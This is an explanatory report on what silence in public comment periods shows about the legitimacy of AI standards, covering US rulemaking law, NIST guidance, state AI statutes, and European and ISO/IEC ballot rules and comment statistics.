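# What silence in public comment periods reveals about the legitimacy of AI standards

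## Comment periods and how AI standards gain authority

A comment period is a fixed time in which a public agency or standards body accepts views on a draft before settling the final text. Some are open to anyone, while others are limited to people or organisations admitted to the process. Bodies that write standards for artificial intelligence (AI) routinely hold comment periods, and later they tend to cite the invitation to comment as a reason to trust the result. Often few people reply, or nobody does. How much that silence can prove depends on what kind of document the draft was and what other people did with it afterwards.

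Four kinds of document matter here. A legislature passes a law, which binds everyone it covers. An agency rule is also binding, but an agency writes it under power that a law gives it. A voluntary framework is organised advice that a company can follow in full, in part or not at all without being fined. A technical standard also starts out voluntary. It differs from a framework mainly in its wording, which usually sets requirements precise enough for an auditor to check a product or a firm against them.

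Comment periods have their strongest legal basis in agency rulemaking. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments, and answer the significant ones before the rule becomes final, a process called notice and comment. A court can throw out a rule if the agency left a serious objection unanswered. The docket, the public file of the proceeding, is usually on Regulations.gov.

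States also hold comment periods, and Colorado is holding one now on AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which governs automated decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing, requires the attorney general to write detailed rules by 1 January 2027, with public notice, written comment and at least one hearing. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, commented in September 2026, and the state's Department of Law issued a revised draft in October. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, acknowledged "constructive revisions" in response, then asked for at least twelve more months before the duties begin. The privacy group EPIC, together with two consumer and children's organisations, pressed for stronger rules at the same stage. The record therefore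 shows that interests were opposed and that the draft changed after the first round of comments, neither of which a reader could learn from a quiet comment period.

### Three systems that write AI standards

Most AI standards come from outside the rulemaking procedure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes guidance but cannot make companies follow it. Congress directed NIST to develop its main AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), as a voluntary framework. NIST opened the work on 29 July 2021 with a notice in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal. No draft existed yet, so the notice was a request for information with a list of open questions. NIST gave all interested stakeholders, including companies, civil society groups, academic institutions and foreign governments, three weeks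 to respond through a docket on Regulations.gov or by email.

NIST said it would consider the relevant responses and make them public. Notice-and-comment rulemaking requires more, because the agency must also respond to comments. NIST nonetheless described its process as "consensus-driven, open, and collaborative". It is easy to check the claim of openness against the notice, but the claim of consensus is harder to check because someone who read the notice and did not respond has neither joined a consensus nor refused to.

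The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical detail for high-risk systems. Their joint committee, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. The Commission described the arrangement in its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, opened in September 2025. Commission officials observe JTC 21's meetings and comment on drafts, but they do not write the standards, and the committee keeps its working documents internal.

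During the public enquiry, national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France collect comments and vote on a draft European standard. Any stakeholder may comment, according to the Commission. A company in Munich would normally send its remarks to DIN rather than to the Commission. The Commission later decides whether the standard gets legal effect.

ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations in Geneva, follow a similar pattern. Their members are national bodies, and a shared subcommittee, SC 42, writes the AI standards. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for the system an organisation uses to manage its AI work. Anyone outside the committee who wants to comment on a draft must go through their country's national body, which then votes on behalf of the whole country. The rules for these votes include their own provisions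 for missing replies.

### From voluntary to binding

None of these documents is binding when published. Other people give them force later, in several ways.

The EU has the most explicit process for giving standards authority. After CEN and CENELEC deliver a standard, the Commission checks whether it covers the legal requirements it is meant to cover. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and it becomes a harmonised standard with a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat a company that follows it as complying with the matching parts of the law. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to show compliance some other way, which I expect most firms would find unattractive.

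On 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced that the Official Journal now carries the reference to EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems. This was the first citation under the AI Act's quality-management rules. The Commission had earlier considered ISO/IEC 42001 for the same role but rejected it, despite international agreement on its text, because the standard and the Act differ in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems.

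In its 2024 Public.Resource.Org ruling, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission holds that a standard joins EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. On that reading, the public enquiry closes before the standard has any legal effect. Member states and the European Parliament can still formally object once it does, but individuals and companies have no such procedure. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied with the openness of the process, and her office published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) on 27 November.

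American states have tried the looser approach of mentioning a framework in a statute, but the most frequently cited example has been repealed. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required a company using a high-risk AI system to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the latest version of the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework. A company that met this and the section's other duties would have gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise. On 14 May 2026, shortly before the law's postponed start date in June, Governor Jared Polis signed a bill to repeal and replace it. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, is the law behind the current rulemaking and mentions neither NIST nor ISO. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge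 by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Texas is the better example today. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code in force since 1 January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as systems built to incite self-harm. Penalties run up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. However, a defendant escapes liability if it discovers the violation through internal review and substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI RMF, or with another recognised framework. This defence is fairly narrow, and nobody in Texas has to adopt the profile.

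Because the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, the content of the legal defence changes whenever NIST revises the profile, without a vote by the Texas legislature. NIST published the first version in 2024, before the Texas law existed, so a Texan who ignored that draft because it was only voluntary guidance could not have known that it would later help define a legal defence. Future NIST comment periods on the profile will partly be comment periods on Texas law, even if Texans don't notice them.

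California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme in which independent organisations assess AI systems, but leaves the choice of standards for later. Working groups will gather stakeholder input on which AI safety standards to identify, according to a California State Senate press release. In this case, at least, people can comment when a standard is about to gain some public function.

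Purchasing can make a standard binding without legislation. A hospital or a ministry can write the AI RMF into a tender, or require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the winning supplier must comply under an ordinary contract. Other suppliers who want to compete will adopt the document too. The people on whom the buyer uses the system usually have no say in this, and the standards body may never hear of it.

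Standards can also gain authority through lawsuits. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable person would have taken, and published standards can serve as evidence of what that care requires, though they do not settle the matter. In the *T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, a US appeals court held that a whole industry may lag behind what care requires, so following common practice is no complete defence. The law firm Goodwin's alert *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses under the new Colorado law will look to governance frameworks and standards to demonstrate reasonable care. The prediction comes from lawyers who advise such businesses, and courts have not yet tested it under this law. If it proves right, NIST's framework will keep some of its influence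 in Colorado even though lawmakers took its name out of the statute.

### Three grounds of legitimacy

Once a standard can determine who pays a penalty or wins a contract, people can fairly ask why they should accept it. A standard is legitimate when there is good reason to accept it as rightly made. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of such reasons in democratic government, input (the people's participation in decisions) and output (good results for the people). In 2013 Vivien Schmidt, who studies European politics, added a third, throughput, which is the quality of the process in between, including its openness and accountability.

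A comment period could in principle supply some of each, but under different conditions. It supplies participation only if people affected by the standard write in and the drafters address their comments, so that those people help shape the final text. If nobody replies, the comment period has provided only an opportunity to participate. Some would say that a real opportunity is enough, much as an election with a low turnout is still valid. That argument is fairly strong when the people concerned knew about the draft, had the means to answer and understood what was at stake. It is much weaker when the stakes arose only afterwards, as they did with the Generative AI Profile in Texas.

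Of the grounds for a standard's authority, a quiet comment period can best support fair procedure. Regardless of how many people respond, anyone can check whether the standards body published the draft, allowed enough time, accepted comments from everyone and promised to make them public. But how the body treats objections is also an important part of fair procedure, and a period without comments doesn't test it.

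Good results depend least on the comment period. Commenters can improve a draft by finding its mistakes, but a lack of comments doesn't change its quality, so judging that quality requires other evidence. In February 2025, for instance, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail. That review is evidence of the drafts' quality however many public comments they received.

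Claims made for AI standards rarely keep these grounds apart. "We consulted the public" describes a procedure, but it easily turns into "the public accepted this", which is about participation. It can also turn into a kind of endorsement, as can happen when readers mistake an entry in the OLIR Catalog, NIST's online list of mappings between its documents and others, for approval. "Accepted" also leaves open who accepted the standard. It could be the experts on the committee, the national bodies that voted, the companies that will use the standard, or the job applicants and patients whose cases an AI system will help decide. These groups have very different chances of ever seeing a draft. Does a quiet comment period support the claim that a standard was accepted, and if so, by whom?

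## How the rules of each process treat a lack of response

The rules of each process partly determine what silence can prove. A US agency that receives no comments has less to write before finishing a rule, and under one expedited procedure, a rule takes effect only if nobody objects. NIST has few obligations to commenters, so a lack of comments changes little about what it must do. National bodies vote on European and international standards, and abstentions are not counted.

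### Answering comments on US rules

The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider the comments it receives and to publish a "concise general statement" of the final rule's basis and purpose. Courts derived the duty to answer comments from that text. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. wrote that "the opportunity to comment is meaningless" unless the agency responds to significant points. The court considered a point significant if it was relevant to the decision and would require a change to the rule if the agency accepted it. The Supreme Court restated the duty in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015).

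A court may refuse to enforce a rule partly because the agency ignored a comment. The Food and Drug Administration had ordered processors to heat smoked fish to a set temperature to prevent botulism. Commenters objected that this would make whitefish impossible to sell, and the agency never answered them. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), an appeals court in New York refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish processor, partly for that reason. If nobody had raised the objection, the agency would have had nothing to answer and the company would have needed another argument.

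An agency that receives no comments has none to answer, but it must still give reasons for its rule, and the lack of comments doesn't count as one. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a rule is arbitrary if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem. A court can therefore strike down a rule that drew no comments.

One objection to the duty to respond to comments is that Congress never wrote it. The statute asks for a "concise" statement, but agencies now publish long explanations to protect themselves in court. The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that demands for such explanations had "ossified" rulemaking, making it so slow and costly that agencies look for ways around it. If he is right, strict rules on answering comments push some decisions into forms such as guidance, which carry no duty to respond.

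### Rules that take effect unless someone objects

When an agency expects no objection to a minor rule, such as approval of a small change to a state's air-quality plan, it can publish a direct final rule. It prints the final text in the Federal Register with a comment deadline and an effective date. If no significant adverse comment arrives, the rule takes effect on that date. If one does, the agency withdraws the rule and goes through ordinary notice and comment, often using a proposal it published on the same day as the direct final rule.

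The usual legal basis for direct final rulemaking is an exemption that lets agencies skip the comment period for good cause, including when comment is "unnecessary". The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies and advises on agency procedure, endorsed the method in its Recommendation 95-4 (1995). It suggested that an adverse comment should stop the rule when the comment raises an issue serious enough to deserve a substantive response in an ordinary rulemaking. In 2024 the Conference issued further advice on involving the public when agencies rely on the exemption.

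Direct final rules come closer than anything else in US law to treating silence as consent. Lars Noah, a law professor, questioned their legal basis in *Doubts About Direct Final Rulemaking* (1999). The method is also somewhat circular, because the agency announces that a rule is uncontroversial, which gives people a reason not to read it, and then takes the lack of comments as confirmation. The agency decides which adverse comments are significant, although a commenter can ask a court to review that decision.

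Direct final rulemaking works better as a safeguard when somebody is watching. In May 2025 the Department of Energy published a batch of direct final rules to cut back its regulations, including one on disabled people's access to new buildings constructed with its funding. The access rule drew thousands of comments, and the department postponed its effective date. If no organised groups had noticed the rule, it would have taken effect on schedule, and its docket would have looked like that of a harmless correction.

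### Losing an argument by not commenting

People who stay silent can also lose the chance to object in court later. Under a doctrine called issue exhaustion, a court may refuse to hear an objection to a rule if nobody raised it with the agency during the comment period. The main argument for the doctrine is that agencies should get a chance to fix a mistake before a judge does. It also stops a company from holding back its best argument for a lawsuit. Some statutes, including the Clean Air Act, impose the requirement, and elsewhere judges have applied it on their own authority.

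In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), groups opposed to opening US roads to Mexican trucks complained that an agency had not studied enough alternatives in its environmental assessment. The Supreme Court held that they had forfeited the objection because they had not proposed any alternatives when the agency asked for comments. The Court added that some flaws may be so obvious that nobody needs to point them out.

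In *Koretoff v. Vilsack* (2013), almond growers lost their challenge to a rule requiring treatment of raw almonds against salmonella because they hadn't raised their legal arguments with the Department of Agriculture in time. Judge Stephen Williams, who agreed with the result, called commenting "the price for a ticket to facial review", meaning a challenge to the whole rule before anyone enforces it. He thought a grower facing enforcement could still raise the objection.

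Other judges have found the doctrine too demanding. The appeals court that covers Texas refused to apply it in *City of Seabrook v. EPA* (1981), reasoning that people would have to read the Federal Register every day and predict how an agency might change its proposal after the comments close. The burden also falls unevenly, because a trade association pays staff to follow dockets, while a small grower probably learns of a rule when it starts to cost money.

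In its Statement 19 (2015), the Administrative Conference advised courts on when to excuse a party that did not comment. It said courts should generally hear an argument if another commenter raised it, the agency considered it on its own, or the agency gave no fair chance to raise it. The same applies to constitutional objections and to points so basic that the agency should have addressed them anyway. Jeffrey Lubbers, who did the underlying research, later wrote an article whose title, *Fail to Comment at Your Own Risk*, reasonably summarizes a US company's position.

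A newer problem is how to treat people who could not have commented. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court let a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees, because the deadline for suing runs from the injury to the business. The Court ruled only on the deadline, so it remains unclear how far issue exhaustion should apply to such a latecomer.

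*Ohio v. EPA*, also from 2024, shows that it can be hard to tell whether commenters were silent on an issue. The Environmental Protection Agency had written a plan to limit air pollution that drifts across state lines. The Supreme Court put the plan on hold by a vote of five to four because the agency had probably failed to answer commenters' concern about whether the plan still made sense if some states dropped out. Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that nobody had raised that objection specifically enough during the comment period.

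Issue exhaustion gives well-advised companies a reason to comment even when they expect the agency to ignore what they say. An empty docket on a binding rule is therefore weak evidence that no such company planned to sue.

### NIST guidance

That inference can't be drawn for NIST's AI documents. The Administrative Procedure Act requires notice and comment only for binding rules, not for interpretive rules or policy statements, and the AI RMF isn't binding. The statute behind the framework, enacted at the start of 2021, directs NIST to seek input from researchers, companies, civil society groups and others. It also provides for public comment on guidelines where appropriate, but it doesn't require NIST to respond to the input or comments it receives.

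In its July 2021 notice, NIST promised to consider relevant responses and publish them, but these commitments were mostly voluntary. The White House budget office had told agencies in a 2007 bulletin to publish their responses to comments on guidance likely to have very large economic effects, though nobody can enforce that bulletin in court.

NIST's process has no counterpart to direct final rules because the notice-and-comment procedure doesn't apply to it, so NIST needs no exemption. After a public comment period, NIST can publish a document or list an entry in the OLIR Catalog whether or not anyone responded.

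Issue exhaustion hardly matters either. Courts review only final agency action, which under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. Voluntary advice would normally fail that test. People who ignored a NIST draft have therefore lost no legal argument, mostly because they had none to begin with.

This is less comfortable in Texas, where substantial compliance with NIST's Generative AI Profile can help a company escape a penalty. Suppose someone told NIST that part of the profile was too lenient and NIST did not reply. If the profile were a binding rule, a court reviewing it could send it back to the agency because of the missing answer. But the legal consequence comes from a Texas statute, so a challenger would probably struggle to hold NIST responsible for it in federal court. A document can therefore gain legal force even though its issuer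 never had a duty to respond to comments on it.

### The European enquiry vote

The European process combines a comment period with a ballot. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a draft goes to the national standards bodies for a 12-week public enquiry, which can be four weeks longer if a member asks before it starts. By CEN's count for 2025, 31 of these bodies (91.2 percent) had an online platform for comments.

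The technical committee must evaluate the comments and decide what to do about each. A second ballot, called the Formal Vote, normally follows the enquiry, but the committee may skip it if the enquiry vote was positive and the committee accepted no technical changes. A draft can therefore go straight to publication if nobody criticised it, or if many people did but the committee rejected every technical change they wanted.

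In CEN, a draft passes if at least 55 percent of the votes cast are in favour and the countries voting yes hold at least 65 percent of the population of all countries that voted. CENELEC instead gives its members fixed weights and requires a simple majority of votes and 71 percent of the weighted votes. For standards the Commission has requested, such as those for the AI Act, both organisations count the votes twice, once for all members and once for Blue-type members, broadly the bodies from the EU and the EFTA countries linked to it. The draft passes if the Blue-type count meets the thresholds, even if the full count does not. If only the full count meets them, the Technical Board discusses the matter, and the Blue-type members can settle it by a weighted vote.

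CEN-CENELEC leave abstentions out of all these calculations, and the voting clauses set no minimum turnout. The percentages therefore measure agreement only among the members that voted. In an extreme case, if only Germany and Malta voted and both said yes, a draft would pass both tests with 100 percent under the clauses as worded.

The result also binds members that did not vote, including any national body that abstained because nobody in its country had commented. Once a standard passes the full count, every member must adopt it as an identical national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

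### Publishing without a second vote

The AI Act drafts ran late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC loosened the conditions for skipping the Formal Vote. Their Technical Boards met on 14 to 16 October and allowed JTC 21's drafts to go to publication without that vote whenever the enquiry vote was positive, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of ETUC, the European trade union confederation. The boards also asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

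Under the ordinary rule, a technical change that the committee accepts leads to a new text and a second ballot. If the Formal Vote is skipped under the exceptional measure, any comments from the enquiry "will be addressed in the next version of the standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). JTC 21 is to start on that version immediately after publishing the first.

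For the first edition, then, commenting can have the same effect as staying silent. A national body that wants a correction before publication has one strong option, which is to vote against the draft and persuade enough other members to do the same. A charity or a small company has no vote and can only try to persuade its national body. The first edition matters because the Commission may cite it in the Official Journal and companies will build their compliance systems around it.

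The high-risk rules of the AI Act need accompanying standards, and CEN and CENELEC wanted these ready by the end of 2026. They called the measure exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that working groups would still see each draft for final comments before the enquiry, which would stay open to all stakeholders. A company might also prefer an imperfect standard now to a better one after its obligations begin. Even so, people have less reason to comment if they know that the text will probably not change.

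EN 18286, the quality management standard that the Commission has since cited, was the first standard approved under the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. It is less clear whether CEN-CENELEC's members voted a second time. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a formal-approval vote as closing on 11 June, but that label could apply with or without a second vote.

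CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* sets out a plan to publish European standards directly by default after a positive enquiry vote, starting in the first quarter of 2027. The committee must first have considered all comments, and a Formal Vote follows only if it agrees technical changes. This is stricter than the measure for the AI Act drafts, which allows comments to be considered later. The Formal Vote will also be cut from eight weeks to four, starting in the last quarter of 2026.

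Skipping the Formal Vote stage saves about 18 weeks under the timetable in CEN-CENELEC's training slides, *Enquiry & Formal Vote* (May 2026). The timetable allows five weeks for editing, five for translation and eight for voting.

The plan also covers silence from the committee itself. After a positive enquiry, the committee has six weeks to say what should happen next. If it doesn't reply, the organisations' management centre will publish the standard anyway. CEN-CENELEC also require the committee to have considered all comments before publication, but it is unclear how the management centre could know this if the committee had not replied.

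Translation timing may also affect how many people respond. Enquiries can now open with only the English text, and the French and German translations can follow up to four weeks later. If the enquiry still lasts 12 weeks, people who need a translation could have only eight weeks to read it. The four-week period for preparing national consultations before the enquiry may reduce this effect.

### ISO and IEC ballots

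ISO and IEC treat a missing response differently depending on the stage of the work. A single edition of their shared rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, now applies to both organisations and to their joint AI subcommittee, SC 42. It took effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). National bodies can join a committee as participating members, which must vote, or as observers, which may comment.

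At the proposal stage, silence can block a project. Under the ISO/IEC (2026) rules, a new standard needs approval from two thirds of the participating members that vote, and several members must also commit experts to the work (at least five in a committee of 17 or more members). A proposal therefore fails if nobody will work on it, even if every member supports it. Similarly, CEN and CENELEC adopt a project only if at least five members commit to take part.

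Later stages require much less. Before a draft goes to a full ballot, the committee's chair must judge whether there is consensus, which the Directives define partly as "the absence of sustained opposition" on substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned. Opposition counts as sustained only if someone expresses it in a minuted meeting and keeps it up, so people who were never in the meeting cannot oppose a draft in this sense. The definition also requires an effort to take account of the views of all parties concerned, but the committee's leaders judge whether that effort was enough.

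The draft international standard then goes to all national bodies for a 12-week ballot. It passes if at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. ISO/IEC exclude abstentions from both counts, as well as votes against the draft that come without technical comments. A national body that objects on ethical or political grounds therefore has to put its case in technical terms for its vote to count.

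Suppose a committee has 32 participating members and no other national body votes. Twelve vote in favour, four vote against and 16 abstain. Abstentions do not count, so 75 percent of the votes are in favour. The other 25 percent are against, which is the most the rules allow. The draft passes with the support of 37.5 percent of the participating members.

The result is also fragile, as some variations on the same invented ballot show.

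| Invented ballot of 32 members | For | Against | Share for (needs two thirds) | Share against (at most 25%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described, 16 abstain | 12 | 4 | 75% | 25% | Passes |
| One abstaining member votes against | 12 | 5 | 70.6% | 29.4% | Fails |
| One vote against lacks technical comments | 12 | 3 | 80% | 20% | Passes |
| The 16 abstaining members split evenly | 20 | 12 | 62.5% | 37.5% | Fails |

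If the abstaining members had voted and split evenly, 20 members would have supported the draft instead of 12, but it would have failed. A draft with "75 percent approval" can therefore have fewer supporters than one that fails.

ISO/IEC still have a good reason to exclude abstentions from the count. They encourage a national body to abstain if it lacks national consensus or expert input on a ballot. If abstentions counted as votes against, bodies with no view on a draft could block work that others need. However, the approval percentage can mislead when it is quoted without the number of abstentions.

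After a successful ballot, a draft goes directly to publication if it has no technical changes and to another ballot if it does. Committees must respond to all comments they receive, including insignificant ones, so their duty is broader on paper than the one US courts impose. The Directives allow parties with sustained objections to appeal, but a member of the public who commented through a national body has no equivalent of a US lawsuit over an unanswered point. At the six-week final approval ballot, the committee simply keeps all comments for the next review.

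ISO/IEC distinguish between an abstention and a missing ballot, even though neither affects the count. A participating member that fails to vote on a proposal, an enquiry draft or a final draft gets a reminder. If it does not reply satisfactorily within four weeks, it becomes an observer and can ask for its old status back after 12 months. An abstention counts as taking part, so a member can abstain on every draft and remain a participating member. In the invented ballot, the 16 abstentions could come from members that had studied the text closely or from members that wanted to avoid the reminder.

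On routine questions, ISO and IEC do accept silence as approval. A committee can circulate a question it expects to be uncontroversial, and the answer is yes if no participating member objects within four weeks. One objection forces a vote. This resembles a direct final rule, but the members whose silence counts receive the question and have a duty to follow the work. Their silence is therefore stronger evidence of agreement than silence after a Federal Register notice, which may have had no readers.

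The public's silence gets less attention. National bodies are responsible for taking account of all relevant interests in their country, but a body that heard from nobody at home is only encouraged to abstain and may still vote yes. A yes vote based on one company's view counts the same as one based on a hundred submissions.

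## How often comment periods draw no response

Judging a silent comment period requires knowing how many comparable ones were also silent. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord collected the comments on US federal rules posted to Regulations.gov from 2005 to 2020. In *Public Pressure*, a study of who writes to agencies and why, he reports that more than a third of over 25,000 proposed rules received no comments, and roughly another third received between one and ten. The yearly breakdown in his *Supplementary Figures* shows little change, with most proposed rules drawing fewer than ten comments in each of the sixteen years.

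US federal agencies publish about 3,700 proposed rules a year, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a review by the Government Accountability Office. If a third of them draw no comments, that makes about 1,200 unanswered comment periods a year.

Silence can still be some evidence that a draft is harmless, if people stay silent less often when a draft would hurt them. In an invented example, half of all drafts contain something harmful to the people they affect, and 40 percent of the harmless drafts draw no comments, against 25 percent of the harmful ones. About a third of all drafts then draw no comments, as in Judge-Lord's data. Someone who sees a silent docket should lower their estimate of the chance of harm from 50 percent to about 38 percent. That change is modest, and there would be none if harmful drafts drew no comments as often as harmless ones. Nobody seems to have measured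 those two rates for AI standards.

Other counts also show that the typical docket is nearly empty. In *How regulatory comments have changed from Obama to Trump*, FiscalNote, which sells software for tracking legislation and regulation, compares the last three years of the Obama administration with the beginning of the first Trump administration. The median is three comments per docket in both periods, while the mean rises from 253 to 2,605. A few proceedings caused the rise, above all the 2017 repeal of net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. Judge-Lord also gives an average of around ten comments per rule. This can't be an ordinary mean, because his 58 million comments average more than a thousand per docket, and is probably a typical value on the logarithmic scale that his charts use.

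In 2012, 89 percent of regulations with at least one comment had 100 or fewer, according to *Most regulations get little attention* by the Sunlight Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigned for open government. Only 102 proposals drew 1,000 or more. Because the foundation left out rules with no comments, its figure can't show how often comment periods draw no response. If a third of rules drew none that year, as in Judge-Lord's longer period, about 93 percent would have had 100 or fewer. The figure also leaves out the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which did not take part in Regulations.gov.

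One of the foundation's examples was a proposal on standards for food containers that drew four comments in two months. They came from a trade association, two companies in the industry, and a farmer who had read about the proposal in a government newsletter. A consumer advocate told the foundation that the rule mostly updated industry standards and had little effect on consumers, so the small number of comments was probably harmless in that case.

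Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a US agency that wants to collect information from the public, for instance with a new form, must also publish a notice and allow 60 days for comment first. OMB, the White House budget office, set out the procedure in its regulation *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995). No overall response rate for these notices seems to exist. However, an agency must summarise the comments it received when it later asks OMB to approve the form, so someone could count the summaries that report none.

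There is also no base rate for how often voluntary guidance, such as NIST's on AI, draws no comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) covers comments to 44 federal agencies from 2016 to 2026 and lists 28 NIST dockets with 72,271 comments in total. It lists only dockets with at least one comment, so a NIST draft that drew none would not appear. Guidance probably draws no comments more often than binding rules do, because companies don't need to comment on it to preserve their objections for court, as issue exhaustion can require for binding rules.

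### Rules with no proposal to comment on

Some final rules received no comments because the agency never asked for any. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) examined a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 through 2010. Agencies had published no proposal for about 35 percent of the 568 major rules from that period, those with large economic effects, and for about 44 percent of the roughly 30,000 others. They usually justified this with the good cause exemption, which is also the legal basis for direct final rules. Among sampled rules without a proposal, agencies invoked the exemption for 77 percent of the major rules and 61 percent of the nonmajor ones.

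Combining this with Judge-Lord's count gives a rough estimate. If a third of the nonmajor rules that had a proposal drew no comments, then about six in ten nonmajor rules became final without anyone commenting on a draft. The estimate is crude because the two counts cover periods that only partly overlap, and some proposals never become final rules. Still, it suggests that a reader who finds no comments on a minor US rule should first check whether it had a comment period.

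Agencies sometimes issue a rule without first proposing it, then invite comments. GAO examined 123 major rules issued without a proposal and found that agencies had requested comments on 77 of them. For 26 of those 77, the agency neither responded to comments nor issued a follow-up rule. Comment counts alone don't show this lack of response. One of the 26 rules, which defined a pre-existing condition for the purposes of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, drew 4,627 comments, but the agency had published no response when GAO finished its review.

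### A few dockets hold most of the comments

Most comments go to a tiny share of dockets. Judge-Lord found organised pressure campaigns on 816 (about 2 percent) of the 42,426 rulemaking dockets that invited comments from 2005 to 2020. Those 816 dockets received 99.07 percent of all comments, nearly all of them form letters. The ten busiest received a third of the total, led by the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's climate rule for power plants, with almost 4.4 million. The other 41,610 dockets received about 540,000 comments, an average of 13 each, and the typical docket received fewer than that.

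Those numbers leave out the FCC, which runs its own comment system. When Spangher and colleagues added 15 other federal systems to Regulations.gov, they counted 42.3 million comments for 2016 to 2026, 30.6 million of them in the FCC's system. About 25 million of the FCC comments came from a single proceeding, on net neutrality in 2017.

The number of comments a proposed rule receives depends more on organised campaigns than on the rule's importance. Judge-Lord attributes over 80 percent of public comments to mobilisation by 100 organisations. The Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration publish many proposed rules, mostly on transport safety, and campaigns rarely target them. A draft standard on AI quality management is probably closer to a Coast Guard rule than to the Clean Power Plan, so it is better compared with the majority of rules, which draw little comment. This is a judgement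 based on subject matter, and a draft that affected a well-organised group could draw more comments.

Even when a docket receives many comments, parts of the proposed rule draw none. Spangher and colleagues split 558 proposed rules into provisions (the separate requirements, permissions and exceptions in each text) and used language models to match comments to them. In a typical docket, commenters addressed 46 percent of the provisions, and half of those drew at most two distinct points. The researchers included only dockets where at least three points matched a provision, so the share of provisions addressed across all dockets must be lower.

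*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) found far more silence in longer and more contested rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The researchers extracted 12,243 proposed obligations from 29 rulemakings. Only 212 had a comment opposing them and 312 had one in support, with some in both groups, so at most about 4 percent drew a clear position either way. The figure is low partly because many comments arrived as attachments, and the researchers recovered only a sample of those.

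Fan and Yao also compared the proposed rules with the final ones and found that commenters had not addressed most of the obligations that the EPA revised. The agency evidently had other reasons for these revisions, such as second thoughts by its own staff. When a standards body says that nobody objected to a particular clause, the lack of objections may be normal, even in a consultation with hundreds of responses.

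### Europe: one zero and what it covers

CEN's report to the European Commission for 2025 contains a zero that is easy to misread. Article 4 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU law on standardisation, covers drafts of national standards. If the Dutch standards body is drafting its own standard, another country's standards body, a European standards organisation or the Commission can ask to see the draft and comment on it. The Dutch body must reply and take the comments into account. If a comment warns that the standard would harm the EU's internal market, the Dutch body must also consult the European standards organisations and the Commission before adopting the text.

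CEN's members reported two requests for national drafts under this article in 2025. They had supplied one draft and promised the other when it was ready. They received no comments.

The standards for the AI Act don't go through this channel because they are European drafts. They receive comments during the public enquiry, which the Article 4 figures do not cover, so the figure of "zero comments in 2025" is not evidence of European indifference to draft standards.

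The absence of comments under Article 4 does not show that national bodies ignored each other's work. During 2025 they made 23 requests to take an active part in another body's committees and 36 for passive involvement, which means receiving the documents and commenting by correspondence. Every request succeeded. A body with doubts about another body's draft could raise them through either route, probably less formally than in an Article 4 comment.

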